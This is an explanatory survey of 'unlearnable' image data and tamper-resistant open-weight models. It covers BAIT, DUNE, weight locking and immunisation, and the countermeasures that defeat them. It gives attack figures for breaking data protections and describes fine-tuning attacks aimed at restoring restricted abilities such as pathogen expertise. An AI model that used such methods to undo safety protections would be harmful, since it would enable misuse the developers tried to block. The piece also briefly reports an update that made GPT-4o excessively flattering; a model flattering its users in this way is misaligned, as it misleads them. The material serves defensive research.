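# Stopping selected fine-tuning outcomes with protected data or resistant models

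## What does it mean to make something unlearnable?

Data is "unlearnable" when training on it doesn't make a model any better at the task it would normally learn from that data. The data's owner can make it unlearnable by altering it before publication. Researchers also study a related method, under names such as tamper resistance, immunisation and locking, in which a model's developer prepares the model before release so that further training towards a chosen outcome fails or takes a lot of resources. The word "unlearnable" overstates what either method achieves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make undoing them very laborious.

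Two cases show what is at stake. An illustrator posts her pictures online to find clients, and she does not want an image generator to imitate her style. A company publishes a language model for anyone to download, and it does not want anyone to train that model into an expert on dangerous pathogens. The imitated style and the pathogen expertise are the restricted outcomes. Everything the protector wants to keep working is the retained use: people looking at the pictures, or people running the language model and adapting it to legal drafting. The attacker is whoever wants the restricted outcome. (Papers on data often use that word the other way round, because altering training data to spoil a model is itself a known attack, called data poisoning.)

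### Training, fine-tuning and release

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in steps. In each step, the developer feeds the network a batch of examples, scores its mistakes with a single number called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. People measure the length of a training run in steps or, for language models, in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model takes in.

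Most of this happens once, in pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, often at a small fraction of the original cost. Someone who wants to copy the illustrator can therefore fine-tune a pretrained image generator on her pictures instead of building one.

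Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Users of a closed model send requests to the company's servers, where the company can watch for abuse and install fixes. An attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model on their own machines, so any protection has to be built into the weights.

### Blocking one outcome and keeping the rest

The hard part of making something unlearnable is selectivity, which means blocking the restricted outcome while preserving the retained use. Protection is easy without that requirement. Covering a painting with a black rectangle keeps a generator from learning its style, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can get strong resistance by overwriting a model's weights with noise.

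In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) named this aim "task blocking". A pretrained model meets their demanding standard if it helps an attacker so little that they would rather start from scratch. They tested this with a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The model had to keep recognising each person's profession but resist fine-tuning to recognise the person's gender. After the treatment, fine-tuning for gender worked about as well as on a network with random weights, and the model could still recognise professions. The paper left open whether people could still fine-tune a blocked model well for a range of other harmless tasks, which is a large part of why they want open weights.

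Rosati and colleagues (2024) treat that gap as a separate requirement in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which sets four conditions for a defence. Resistance means that harmful training either never pushes the model past a threshold of harmfulness set by the defender or takes many steps to do so. Stability means that performance on harmless tasks stays about the same. Generalisation means that resistance holds against harmful examples the defender never saw. Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning still works in about the same number of steps. They call trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still safe from harmful fine-tuning, but they expect that people with innocent purposes would press to undo such a defence.

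*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Apple, that deliberately makes a model harder to train. It replaces blocks of the network with much deeper and thinner ones that compute nearly the same outputs. The model runs about as efficiently as before, but training it takes more memory and time, whatever the training is for. An attacker can't avoid this by choosing a different dataset, and a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own notes also needs the extra memory and time.

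For pictures, selectivity mostly means that people should not notice the change. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names two basic properties, unlearnability and imperceptibility, and distinguishes the approach from related techniques. Machine unlearning removes the influence of data from a model that has already trained on it. An adversarial example is an altered input that misleads a trained model when it is used. Unlearnable data acts earlier, on the training itself.

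### The same problem, written twice

Both protections are two-level optimisation problems. One party makes a choice, a second party optimises for its own goals in response, and the first party has to judge its choice by the result.

For the data owner, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write the problem like this:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\,L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\,\big]$$

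$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i} L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The formula is easier to read from the bottom. In the bottom line, x_i is the i-th published picture, and y_i is what the model should connect with it, such as the label "hen". The perturbation δ_i is the small change that the owner adds to the picture. F is the attacker's model, θ its weights, and L the loss. "Arg min" gives the weights that minimize the total loss on the perturbed pictures, which are the weights the attacker has at the end of training. They depend on the perturbations, so they are written θ(δ). In the top line, the owner tries to maximize the trained model's average loss (𝔼 means average) on clean pictures drawn from D, the wider population that the published pictures came from.

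So the attacker's training can appear to go perfectly well. The failure shows up only on clean pictures.

S is the set of perturbations the owner allows herself, chosen to keep the data usable for its intended purpose. Fowl and colleagues mostly let each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Random noise of that size does little damage. An image classifier trained on noisy pictures still got 90.5% of clean test pictures right, against 94.6% with no noise. The owner therefore has to search for harmful perturbations, and solving the problem exactly would mean running the attacker's entire training for each small adjustment. Owners instead use shortcuts and a surrogate model, which stands in for the attacker's unknown one.

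The illustrator's version differs in two ways. Her attacker's model produces pictures, so L measures how badly it reconstructs them, and y might be a caption. The attacker also usually starts from pretrained weights, whereas Fowl and colleagues assume training from scratch.

Tamirisa and colleagues write the developer's problem as follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{attack\sim A_{train}}\big[\,L_{TR}(attack(\theta);D_{TR})\,\big]+\lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta;D_{retain})$$

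Now θ stands for the weights that the developer is going to publish. attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them for a number of steps, and A_train is the collection of simulated attacks from which the developer samples. D_TR is a dataset about the restricted outcome, and L_TR is a score that falls as the attacked model gets worse at that outcome. In the simplest version, which Henderson and colleagues used, L_TR is the attacker's own loss with a minus sign, so lowering the score raises the attacker's loss. The last term keeps the loss low on D_retain, a sample of the retained uses, and also penalises drift in the model's internal activity on that sample. The two λ's set the balance between blocking the restricted outcome and preserving the retained uses.

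The second level is inside attack(θ), because the simulated attacker also minimises a loss. The protector spoils the attacker's training data in the illustrator's problem and picks the attacker's starting point in the company's. In both cases the protector prepares against a simulated attacker, so the protection may not hold against a different one. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore tested their models against up to 26 attacks, many of which they had not used in training.

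Sakamoto and colleagues object that there is something self-defeating in using optimisation to find weights that resist optimisation, when the attacker has the same tools. In a toy test on a two-layer network that reads handwritten digits, they used the usual training method to search for weights that preserved the network's behaviour while lying far from the original weights, or in a region where the loss curves sharply. They tried 29 settings of the balance between the two goals and three step sizes. No run achieved both goals, even though such weights exist and can be written down by hand. This result is grounds for suspicion more than a refutation, because the network was tiny and neither distance nor sharpness directly measures how hard a model is to fine-tune.

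### Who controls what

The illustrator knows her own data but has to guess what model will be trained on it. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term for training examples perturbed in this way, assumes an owner who can alter only her own portion of the data, has no say in the training, and cannot change anything afterwards. In the threat model of *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the attacker chooses the architecture, the initial weights and the whole training procedure. The attacker can also treat the pictures first, by re-encoding or restoring them or by applying a countermeasure aimed at the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that protections for visual content most often collapse against informed countermeasures like these, and that most published tests still use attackers who adapt weakly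 or not at all. The rest of the training set, which *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) treats as unknown to the data owner, may include clean copies of the illustrator's work collected before she began protecting it.

The company, by contrast, knows exactly which model it will publish and can test attacks on it beforehand, but it has to guess the attacker's data. Rosati and colleagues assume that the defender never sees the attacker's examples. At best, the defender has other examples from the same domain. A harder test is whether a defence built on toxic text also resists training on harmful questions and answers. An attacker who holds the weights can also change the architecture and the loss function, and can switch off any filter that comes with the model.

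Neither protector can recall what it has released. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, had made it excessively flattering, and restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open release as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. A developer that releases the weights loses the ability to restrict access, monitor use or undo the release, and its later fixes reach only those who choose to install them.

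The same holds for a picture once someone has copied it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies tools that perturb photographs of faces so that recognition systems trained on them misidentify the person. Users perturb a photograph "once and for all", so the perturbation must fool every later model, and an attacker can win by waiting for a model that it doesn't fool. The paper concludes that this is not an arms race, because a better perturbation next year doesn't protect the pictures that attackers already hold.

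The cases do differ in how easily an attacker can find a substitute. An attacker who finds the company's model too resistant can turn to another open model of similar ability, as Henderson and colleagues note, and the company's effort then prevents nothing. The illustrator's style exists mainly in her own pictures, so if she has protected them from the start, her attacker has few other sources.

### Two ways to say how long

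Calendar time runs from the publication of a protection to a successful attack on it, and the result depends on whether the end point is the release of the model that defeats the protection or the publication of the attack. Fawkes, one of the tools that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested, came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a recognition model released eight months later, in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021, failed against a recogniser that the researchers built on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in the same month. Counting to the model's release, LowKey lasted no time at all, although the researchers knew of no existing recognition system that used CLIP. Their paper appeared in June 2021, so counting to the published attack gives LowKey five months and Fawkes eleven. The publication date is on record, but using it makes a protection that nobody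 has tried to attack look durable. All these periods are short compared with how long people need protection, because a system trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

Relearning cost is what an attacker must spend to bring the restricted outcome back to a stated level. Sakamoto and colleagues define the general quantity, the cost of adapting a published model g to a task T at performance level p, as

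$$C_T(g\to p)=\min_{A}\ C(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad perf_T(A(g))\ge p$$

Here A is any procedure the attacker could actually carry out, C(A) is the amount of resources it requires, and A(g) is the resulting model. An experiment can show that one attack succeeded with a given amount of resources, but it cannot show that no attack needs fewer, so measured values are upper limits on the minimum needed for relearning, and later work may lower them. The measure also detects superficial protection. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that models trained on unlearnable data can score badly at first but recover the hidden knowledge after a small change to their weights.

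The unit used to measure an attacker's effort can change which protection looks best. In an invented example, three copies of the same language model each have a different protection, and an attacker brings each copy back to the same score. A GPU-hour is one hour on one training chip.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Tokens per step | 8,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
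| Total tokens | 8 million | 20 million | 4 million |
| GPU-hours | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Data the attacker must buy | $400 | $100 | $0 |
| Total, at $2 per GPU-hour | $416 | $140 | $80 |

Defence A can be overcome only with many small training steps on specialised text, which costs money. Defence B can be overcome in a few steps with very large batches. Defence C makes training on each token take ten times as long. From strongest to weakest, the defences rank A, C, B by steps; B, A, C by tokens; C, B, A by GPU-hours; and A, B, C by dollars.

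Sakamoto and colleagues prove that, for ordinary fine-tuning and under stated assumptions about memory and speed, their lock multiplies the GPU-hours an attacker needs even if the attacker needs no more tokens. In that case, counting tokens would show no protection.

GPU-hours also include the attacker's failed attempts. If A takes ten failed runs before one works, its total rises from 8 to 88 GPU-hours, which is more than C's. Published tests differ in how hard the attacker searches for a run that works. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *TamperBench* that the field has no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance. Their benchmark searches over training settings for every pairing of model and attack.

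The cost of relearning has an upper limit because an attacker who can afford to pretrain a comparable model, or to train a fresh one on the protected model's outputs (distillation), can ignore the protection. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that no lock can stop an attacker with that budget. If a free substitute exists, the limit drops to the cost of fine-tuning it. Only one attacker may have to pay, since if the first spends $416 to defeat A and posts the resulting weights, the second spends nothing, and the company cannot recall those weights either.

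## How do unlearnable examples work, and do they survive pretrained models?

Unlearnable examples work by giving a network something easier to learn than what the picture shows. The owner adds to each picture a faint pattern tied to its label. The network learns the pattern, so it fails on clean pictures, which lack the pattern. This works well against an attacker who trains a network from scratch, but much less well against one who starts from a pretrained network, which is common practice. A 2026 method called BAIT still works against pretrained networks in its inventors' own tests, but they left out some of the attacks most likely to weaken it.

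Nearly all of this research concerns classifiers, which sort pictures into classes. (Glaze and Mist, which artists use against image generators, are a separate case.) Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Random guessing gets 10% of the test pictures right, and ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer image network, gets about 94% right after training from scratch on the clean pictures. Lower test accuracy after training on protected pictures means stronger protection.

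### Making the label too easy to predict

A network learns from its mistakes. If the loss on a picture is already close to zero, training on that picture barely moves the weights. Huang and colleagues turned this into a way of protecting data, which they call error-minimising noise: the owner lowers the loss in advance, so that little is left to learn. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, write this as a double minimisation. In the symbols of the previous section, with F now standing for the surrogate, it is

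$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta\in S}\ \sum_{i} L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The owner solves this by alternating between training the surrogate and adjusting the noise. She trains the surrogate for a few batches on the pictures with their current noise. Then she freezes it and works out, for every colour value in every picture, whether raising or lowering that value would reduce the loss. She nudges each value in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this a few times before training the surrogate again with the new noise. She stops when the surrogate classifies almost every noisy picture correctly, because by then the noise alone is enough to predict the label.

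Both minimisations lower the same loss, which makes this far easier than the owner's full problem from the previous section, where she had to maximise a model's loss while training minimised it. The drawback is that the formula doesn't include clean pictures. The owner is relying on the noise being so useful for lowering the loss that the network learns little else from the pictures.

She can compute separate noise for each picture (sample-wise noise), or one pattern for all the hens and another for all the ducks (class-wise noise).

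The usual limit of 8/255 for each colour value is about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest, but the changes add up. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If a network has learned to add the numbers a pattern raises and subtract those it lowers, the pattern contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to the total. If the colour values varied independently from picture to picture by about a quarter of the range, the rest of the total would typically vary by √3,072 × 0.25, or about 14, so the pattern's contribution would be roughly seven times as large as that variation. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be similar, so a pattern that flips quickly from one pixel to the next stands out even more.

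Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising noise method uses a surrogate model already trained on clean pictures to find changes that make the surrogate misclassify them. In the targeted version, the owner alters each hen picture to make the surrogate classify it as a duck, then publishes it with the label "hen". The picture still looks like a hen to people. A network trained on these pictures learns to associate duck features with the label "hen", so it misclassifies clean pictures of ducks. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, measured 7.96% accuracy after training on such data. A network can only score this far below guessing if it has learned something about the pictures and attached it to the wrong labels.

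### A shortcut with two features

Researchers call a rule that works on the training data but not elsewhere a shortcut. In an invented example, a classifier has to tell five hens from five ducks. It can use one natural feature, a red comb, which is visible on four of the hens. One of the ducks has a red face that looks like a comb, so the natural feature gives the right answer for eight pictures out of ten. The owner now adds a faint pattern to every hen and to none of the ducks. Suppose training arrives at this rule:

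score = 0.5 × comb + 6 × pattern − 3

Comb and pattern are each 1 if present and 0 if not, and a positive score means "hen".

| Picture | Score in training | Score when clean | Clean, with the cut-off moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hens, comb visible | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.25 |
| One hen, comb hidden | 3 | −3 | −0.25 |
| One duck with a red face | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0.25 |
| Four ordinary ducks | −3 | −3 | −0.25 |
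| Correct | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The rule classifies every training picture correctly, with an average logistic loss of 0.04. The best possible rule based on the comb alone has a loss of 0.50. Training therefore favours the pattern, and once the loss is that low, further training barely increases the weight on the comb. Clean pictures lack the pattern, so the classifier labels them all as ducks.

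The last column keeps the same weight on the comb but changes the cut-off from −3 to −0.25. Accuracy returns to eight in ten, the same as without the owner's pattern. The classifier had learned something about combs, but the large cut-off kept that from showing in its accuracy.

Measurements on real networks fit the first half of this explanation. Each training step changes the weights by −η·g_protected, where η is the step size and g_protected is the gradient of the loss on protected pictures. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on clean pictures by −η(g_clean · g_protected), where g_clean is the gradient of that loss. If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the loss on clean pictures barely changes. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) compared the two gradients for several kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 data and found them nearly at right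 angles within ten passes through the data.

It is less clear what makes a pattern easy enough to serve as a shortcut. Linear separability, meaning that a weighted sum of the noise's values is enough to tell which class it belongs to, evidently helps but isn't required. It used to be the leading explanation, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could sort the noise from most methods almost perfectly. But a linear classifier reached only 39.58% accuracy on autoregressive noise, which comes from a formula instead of a search, and that noise still cut a network's accuracy to 13.77%.

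### Early countermeasures

The first countermeasure was adversarial training, a standard way of making networks robust. It trains the network on pictures altered slightly to raise the loss, which is almost the exact opposite of what error-minimising noise does. Huang and colleagues already saw this weakness in their first paper, where adversarial training restored accuracy to about 79% and augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, restored it to 58.51%.

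Fu and colleagues then found that stronger adversarial training restored accuracy to 88.62%, compared with 89.51% for the same training on clean images, so the noise had almost no effect. Error-maximising noise was even more fragile. The weakest adversarial training they tried restored accuracy to 92.16%, compared with 93.74% on clean images.

Their answer was to add a third level to the optimisation. The owner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after an imagined attacker has made the worst small alteration to the picture:

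$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta\in S}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{|a_i|\le r}\ L(F(x_i+\delta_i+a_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

Here a_i is the attacker's alteration to the i-th picture, and r is the most it may change any colour value. The owner's limit has to be larger than r, or the attacker can cancel the noise. The owner also has to average over ordinary changes such as cropping. When Fu and colleagues left out this averaging, accuracy under one strength of adversarial training rose from 30.69% to 91.76%. With the averaging, the strongest adversarial training they tried reached only 48.16% accuracy.

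That result held for about fourteen months. In May 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported 87.07% accuracy on the robust noise, using the same countermeasure, adversarial training, with different training settings. Adversarial training takes several times more computation per step, and it lowered their accuracy on clean data from 94.37% to 87.16%. They concluded that nobody had yet recovered the full accuracy of clean training.

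They also built orthogonal projection, an attack that needs much less compute and removes whatever a linear classifier can pick up. It works best on class-wise noise, which adds the same pattern to every image in a class and so makes the pattern easy to find. Accuracy rose from 14.49% to 89.98% with class-wise error-minimising noise, but reached only 65.17% with the sample-wise kind.

Ordinary image processing turned out to be nearly as effective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, re-tested older methods on ResNet-18 under one set of conditions:

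| Countermeasure | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 31.41% | 25.81% |
| Adversarial training | 69.72% | 82.81% | 59.12% |
| Augmentation chosen to raise the loss | 82.08% | 66.46% | 43.34% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 89.09% | 20.99% | 66.16% |
| JPEG compression | 78.91% | 81.32% | 80.99% |
| Redrawing with a generative model | 82.07% | 86.33% | 82.05% |

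For each of the older methods, at least one countermeasure raises accuracy above 80%. Converting the images to greyscale works best against error-minimising noise and takes the attacker almost no effort. The results of adversarial training also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. Against error-minimising noise, it gave 69.72% here, 85.64% for Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, and 88.62% for Fu and colleagues.

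### What a failed network has still learned

A network with low test accuracy can still have learned something useful, as in the example with the moved cut-off. To check for this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took a network trained on protected pictures and retrained only its last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. This layer turns the network's internal features into a label. As a baseline, they did the same to a network with random weights, which reached 35.97% accuracy.

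Error-maximising noise gave a result of 69.99%, which makes sense because this noise consists of real features under the wrong labels, and retraining the last layer matches those features to the right labels. Error-minimising noise gave 39.56%, hardly above the baseline, and its class-wise version gave 34.09%, slightly below it. So networks still learn from unlearnable data made with some kinds of noise, but hardly at all from data made with the original, error-minimising kind.

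Even 70% isn't much use to an attacker who wants a good classifier, and these figures slightly overstate the attacker's results because they are the best from any point in training. Fu and colleagues got between 79% and 83% by adversarial training on 10,000 clean pictures alone, so an attacker with a few thousand clean pictures may do as well by ignoring the protected ones. The finding matters more for privacy, because an owner can't conclude from a low test score that a model contains no usable information about her pictures.

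### Pretrained networks

All the attacks so far start with protected pictures and an untrained network. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned all their weights on protected pictures. On clean CIFAR-10, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy. The table compares their results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a pretrained one.

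| Protection | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Linearly separable noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| Universal generator | 41.34% | 65.70% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Transferable unlearnable examples are among the strongest protections in the first column and the weakest in the second, where they lower the attacker's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Game-theoretic noise, which is made by treating the owner and attacker as players in a game, seems to survive, but the attacker's accuracy rises to 71.42% on ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family.

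Error-minimising noise had almost no effect on CIFAR-100, where the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 55.53% accuracy, compared with 55.73% on clean data. The noise kept more of its effect on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where accuracy fell from 90.96% to 37.55%. ImageNet, like CIFAR, has many images of animals and vehicles, which may be why pretraining on it helps less with digits.

In the hens and ducks example, a pretrained network can already detect combs well, and probably beaks and webbed feet too. It needs very little training to connect these features to the label, so the added pattern is no longer faster to learn. Li and colleagues support this explanation with two further experiments. When they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, one by one, accuracy on protected data fell steadily. They also measured how much the weights changed during training. On error-minimising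 noise, the weights of a network trained from scratch hardly changed, while those of a pretrained network changed about as much as they did on clean data. The pretrained network's test accuracy also rose along with its training accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of surrogate was the problem by rebuilding three of the older methods around a pretrained one. This helped robust noise somewhat, lowering accuracy from 74.46% to 56.08%. Error-minimising noise barely improved, with accuracy falling from 61.82% to 59.84%, and accuracy with transferable unlearnable examples stayed at about 82.7%.

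The result is less dramatic than it looks. The pretrained attacker's 84.10% on clean pictures is about ten points below what other papers get by training ResNet-18 from scratch, so the fine-tuning method was not especially strong. But for an attacker who has only protected pictures, 82.72% is still far better than 10.67%.

### BAIT

Error-minimising noise always agrees with the picture. The hen pattern only ever appears on hens, so a pretrained network can get the label from the hen, and the owner never finds out which of the two would win in a conflict. BAIT, the remedy of Li and colleagues, creates that conflict on purpose:

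$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[L(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i)\big]$$

The superscripts are classes, and i and j are always different. In the constraint, a pretrained surrogate is trained on pictures of hens with the hen pattern and the label "hen", as the attacker's network will be. In the main objective, the owner puts the duck pattern on a picture of a hen and adjusts the pattern until it overrides what the picture shows and the surrogate classifies the picture as a duck. The owner then publishes each picture with the pattern of its own class, and the attacker's network learns to classify pictures by their patterns.

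Solving the inner problem in full would be too slow, so the owner trains the surrogate for one step, checks the effect on the outer goal and updates the pattern. She also makes the conflicts harder in three stages, first picking the wrong class that the surrogate rates most likely, then a random wrong class, and finally the least likely one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with the first stage alone, 20.60% after adding the second and 14.40% after adding the third.

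Li and colleagues tested BAIT against a broad range of pretrained attackers. When they designed the noise on the same network that the attacker used, accuracy stayed between 14% and 23% for four networks. They also tested noise designed on ResNet-18 against four other convolutional networks and three vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The transformers generally resisted protection better, but BAIT still reduced accuracy more than the older methods did. Against networks pretrained on other data, it held accuracy to 20.58% (CIFAR-100) and 9.75% (SVHN). With three common kinds of augmentation, accuracy reached at most 21.08%. JPEG compression had little effect until its most extreme setting, where accuracy jumped to 68.08%. Clean pictures compressed that much gave 73.95%, so compression this strong also lowers the accuracy an attacker can reach. BAIT was weaker on more detailed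 pictures but still outperformed the other methods, holding accuracy to 24.91% on a set of 102 kinds of flowers.

BAIT's tests include neither adversarial training nor orthogonal projection. Omitting projection is a serious gap because BAIT uses class-wise noise, which projection removed with little computation in 2023. BAIT may still resist projection, since a linear classifier can't necessarily isolate a pattern that can overrule a pretrained network.

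### Frozen layers

An attacker can freeze some layers of a pretrained network, leaving their weights unchanged, and train only the rest. This also reduces the compute needed for training. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) divided ResNet-18 into four blocks and froze different pairs. When the training data contained error-minimising noise, freezing the first two blocks raised accuracy to 64.93%, from 18.47% when training from scratch. With autoregressive noise, accuracy rose from 13.91% to 79.27%, compared with 90.54% on clean data. Freezing the last two blocks instead gave only 12.41% with autoregressive noise.

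The early layers of an image network respond to edges and textures. Wang and colleagues found that protective noise has a larger share of its energy in fine, rapidly changing detail than natural pictures do, and that pretrained early layers respond to it only weakly. When these layers were frozen, the features of a clean picture and its protected copy were almost identical in the first two blocks, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction). Little of the noise therefore reached the layers that could still learn. In a network trained from scratch, the early layers adapt to the noise and amplify it.

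An owner who knows the attacker's exact pretrained weights can design noise that works against them. In one such test, the attacker's model reached only about 28% accuracy, but this rose to 45% or more when the attacker used other weights. Since owners rarely know which weights an attacker will use, Wang and colleagues propose noise whose statistics in the early layers resemble those of natural images, and report that it still works when those layers are frozen.

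Li and colleagues also froze layers one at a time. Freezing either of the first two layers helped the attacker against several older methods, and the protection from game-theoretic noise collapsed when they froze the first. BAIT held up comparatively well. Two groups have independently found this weakness, and exploiting it takes less compute than training every layer because the attacker updates fewer weights.

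### DUNE

While BAIT targets pretrained networks, DUNE, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, is designed to withstand the countermeasures in the earlier table. It starts from the observation that each countermeasure attacks a particular kind of noise. Compression, for instance, removes fine detail, and greyscale removes colour. DUNE therefore combines fine noise with a colour shift. The fine noise stays within the usual 8/255 and pushes each picture towards the class three places further down the list of labels. The colour shift changes the overall amounts of red, green and blue, by the same amounts for every picture in a class. The owner designs both against five saved versions of a surrogate at once, so that they don't depend on the quirks of one version.

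Without countermeasures, a ResNet-18 trained on DUNE's images reached 13.26% accuracy. Accuracy was 24.96% with adversarial training, 28.88% with JPEG compression and 10.18% with greyscale conversion. The most effective of the seven countermeasures was redrawing the images with a generative model, which raised accuracy to 57.49%. Averaged over all seven and the case without countermeasures, accuracy was 23.29% for DUNE, compared with 39.58% for the best of twelve rival methods and 63.00% for error-minimising noise.

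Most of this strength comes from the colour shift. With only the colour shift removed, accuracy under adversarial training rose from 24.41% to 77.50%. The shift has to satisfy three measures of how similar two pictures look, but it doesn't have to stay within the 8/255 limit. Most competing methods weren't allowed to change pictures this way, which may explain some of DUNE's lead.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know how DUNE works. Adding random noise and random colour shifts left accuracy below 30%, but evening out each picture's colours and then compressing it brought accuracy to 67.97%. The same treatment gave around 80% accuracy on data protected by older methods. DUNE therefore still protected better, but 68% is high for an attack that uses only two routine image-processing steps.

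The seven countermeasures don't include starting from a pretrained network, and BAIT's tests don't include adversarial training. So the best results of 2026 are against different attackers, and neither shows what happens when an attacker uses both methods. Certified unlearnability, a proven upper bound on the attacker's accuracy, would avoid this kind of gap, but only for attackers within stated limits.

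### Protecting only part of a dataset

So far the owner has protected every picture the attacker trains on, but in practice she controls only some of them. A fair test then compares the accuracy of a network trained on both protected and clean pictures with that of a network trained on the clean ones alone. If the two are equal, adding the protected pictures did not improve the attacker's accuracy.

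Li and colleagues ran this comparison with a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The model reached 67.57% accuracy when trained on the clean tenth of the data alone and 84.10% when all the data was clean, so the other nine tenths give the attacker another 16.53 points if nobody protects them. When BAIT protected them, the attacker still got about a quarter of that gain (71.88% accuracy). Error-minimising noise left nearly three fifths of it (77.28%), and transferable unlearnable examples left more than nine tenths (82.97%).

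The owner can't spoil the attacker's model when a small part of the training data is left clean, because the network can learn what the objects look like from that part. BAIT reduced accuracy to 14.40% when all the data was protected, but only to 71.88% when 90% was. When the owner protects a tenth of the data with BAIT, accuracy is 83.06%, compared with 83.13% when the owner withholds that tenth. Protecting the pictures here works about as well as not publishing them, and people can still see them.

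Whether protected images are useful to an attacker can depend on the strength of the attacker's adversarial training. Fu and colleagues protected 60% of CIFAR-10 with their robust noise. Under moderate adversarial training, accuracy was 88.45% with the full mixture and 88.65% with the clean images alone, so the protected images added nothing. Under stronger adversarial training, accuracy was 89.61% with the mixture and 85.07% with the clean images alone, so the attacker got the full benefit of the protected images.

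These results are averages over ten classes, with the protected pictures scattered among them. Someone who wants to hide her face from a recognition system is in a better position, because her pictures form a single class and she may be able to protect all of them. Huang and colleagues tested noise on a single class and found that a network could fail on that class while learning the others. But her protection depends on the collection containing no clean photographs of her.

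### Data that one network can learn from

Unlearnable examples block everyone from learning from the data, including people the owner would like to help. A hospital, for example, might want only one partner to train on its scans. In *Ungeneralizable Examples*, Ye and Wang (2024) try to make data that only one authorised network can learn from. The authorised network is a particular architecture with particular initial weights, so the same architecture with different initial weights counts as an attacker.

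The owner knows the authorised network's initial weights, so she can train it on the original pictures and record its weights during training. She then trains a generator to alter the pictures with three goals. First, the gradient on an altered picture should match the gradient on the original at several of the recorded points, so that the authorised network's weights change nearly as they would on clean data. Second, in the feature space of CLIP, OpenAI's image model, the altered picture should lie far from the original and close to the description of a wrong class, which is meant to mislead every other network. Third, the altered pictures should prevent anyone from distilling the authorised network into a new one.

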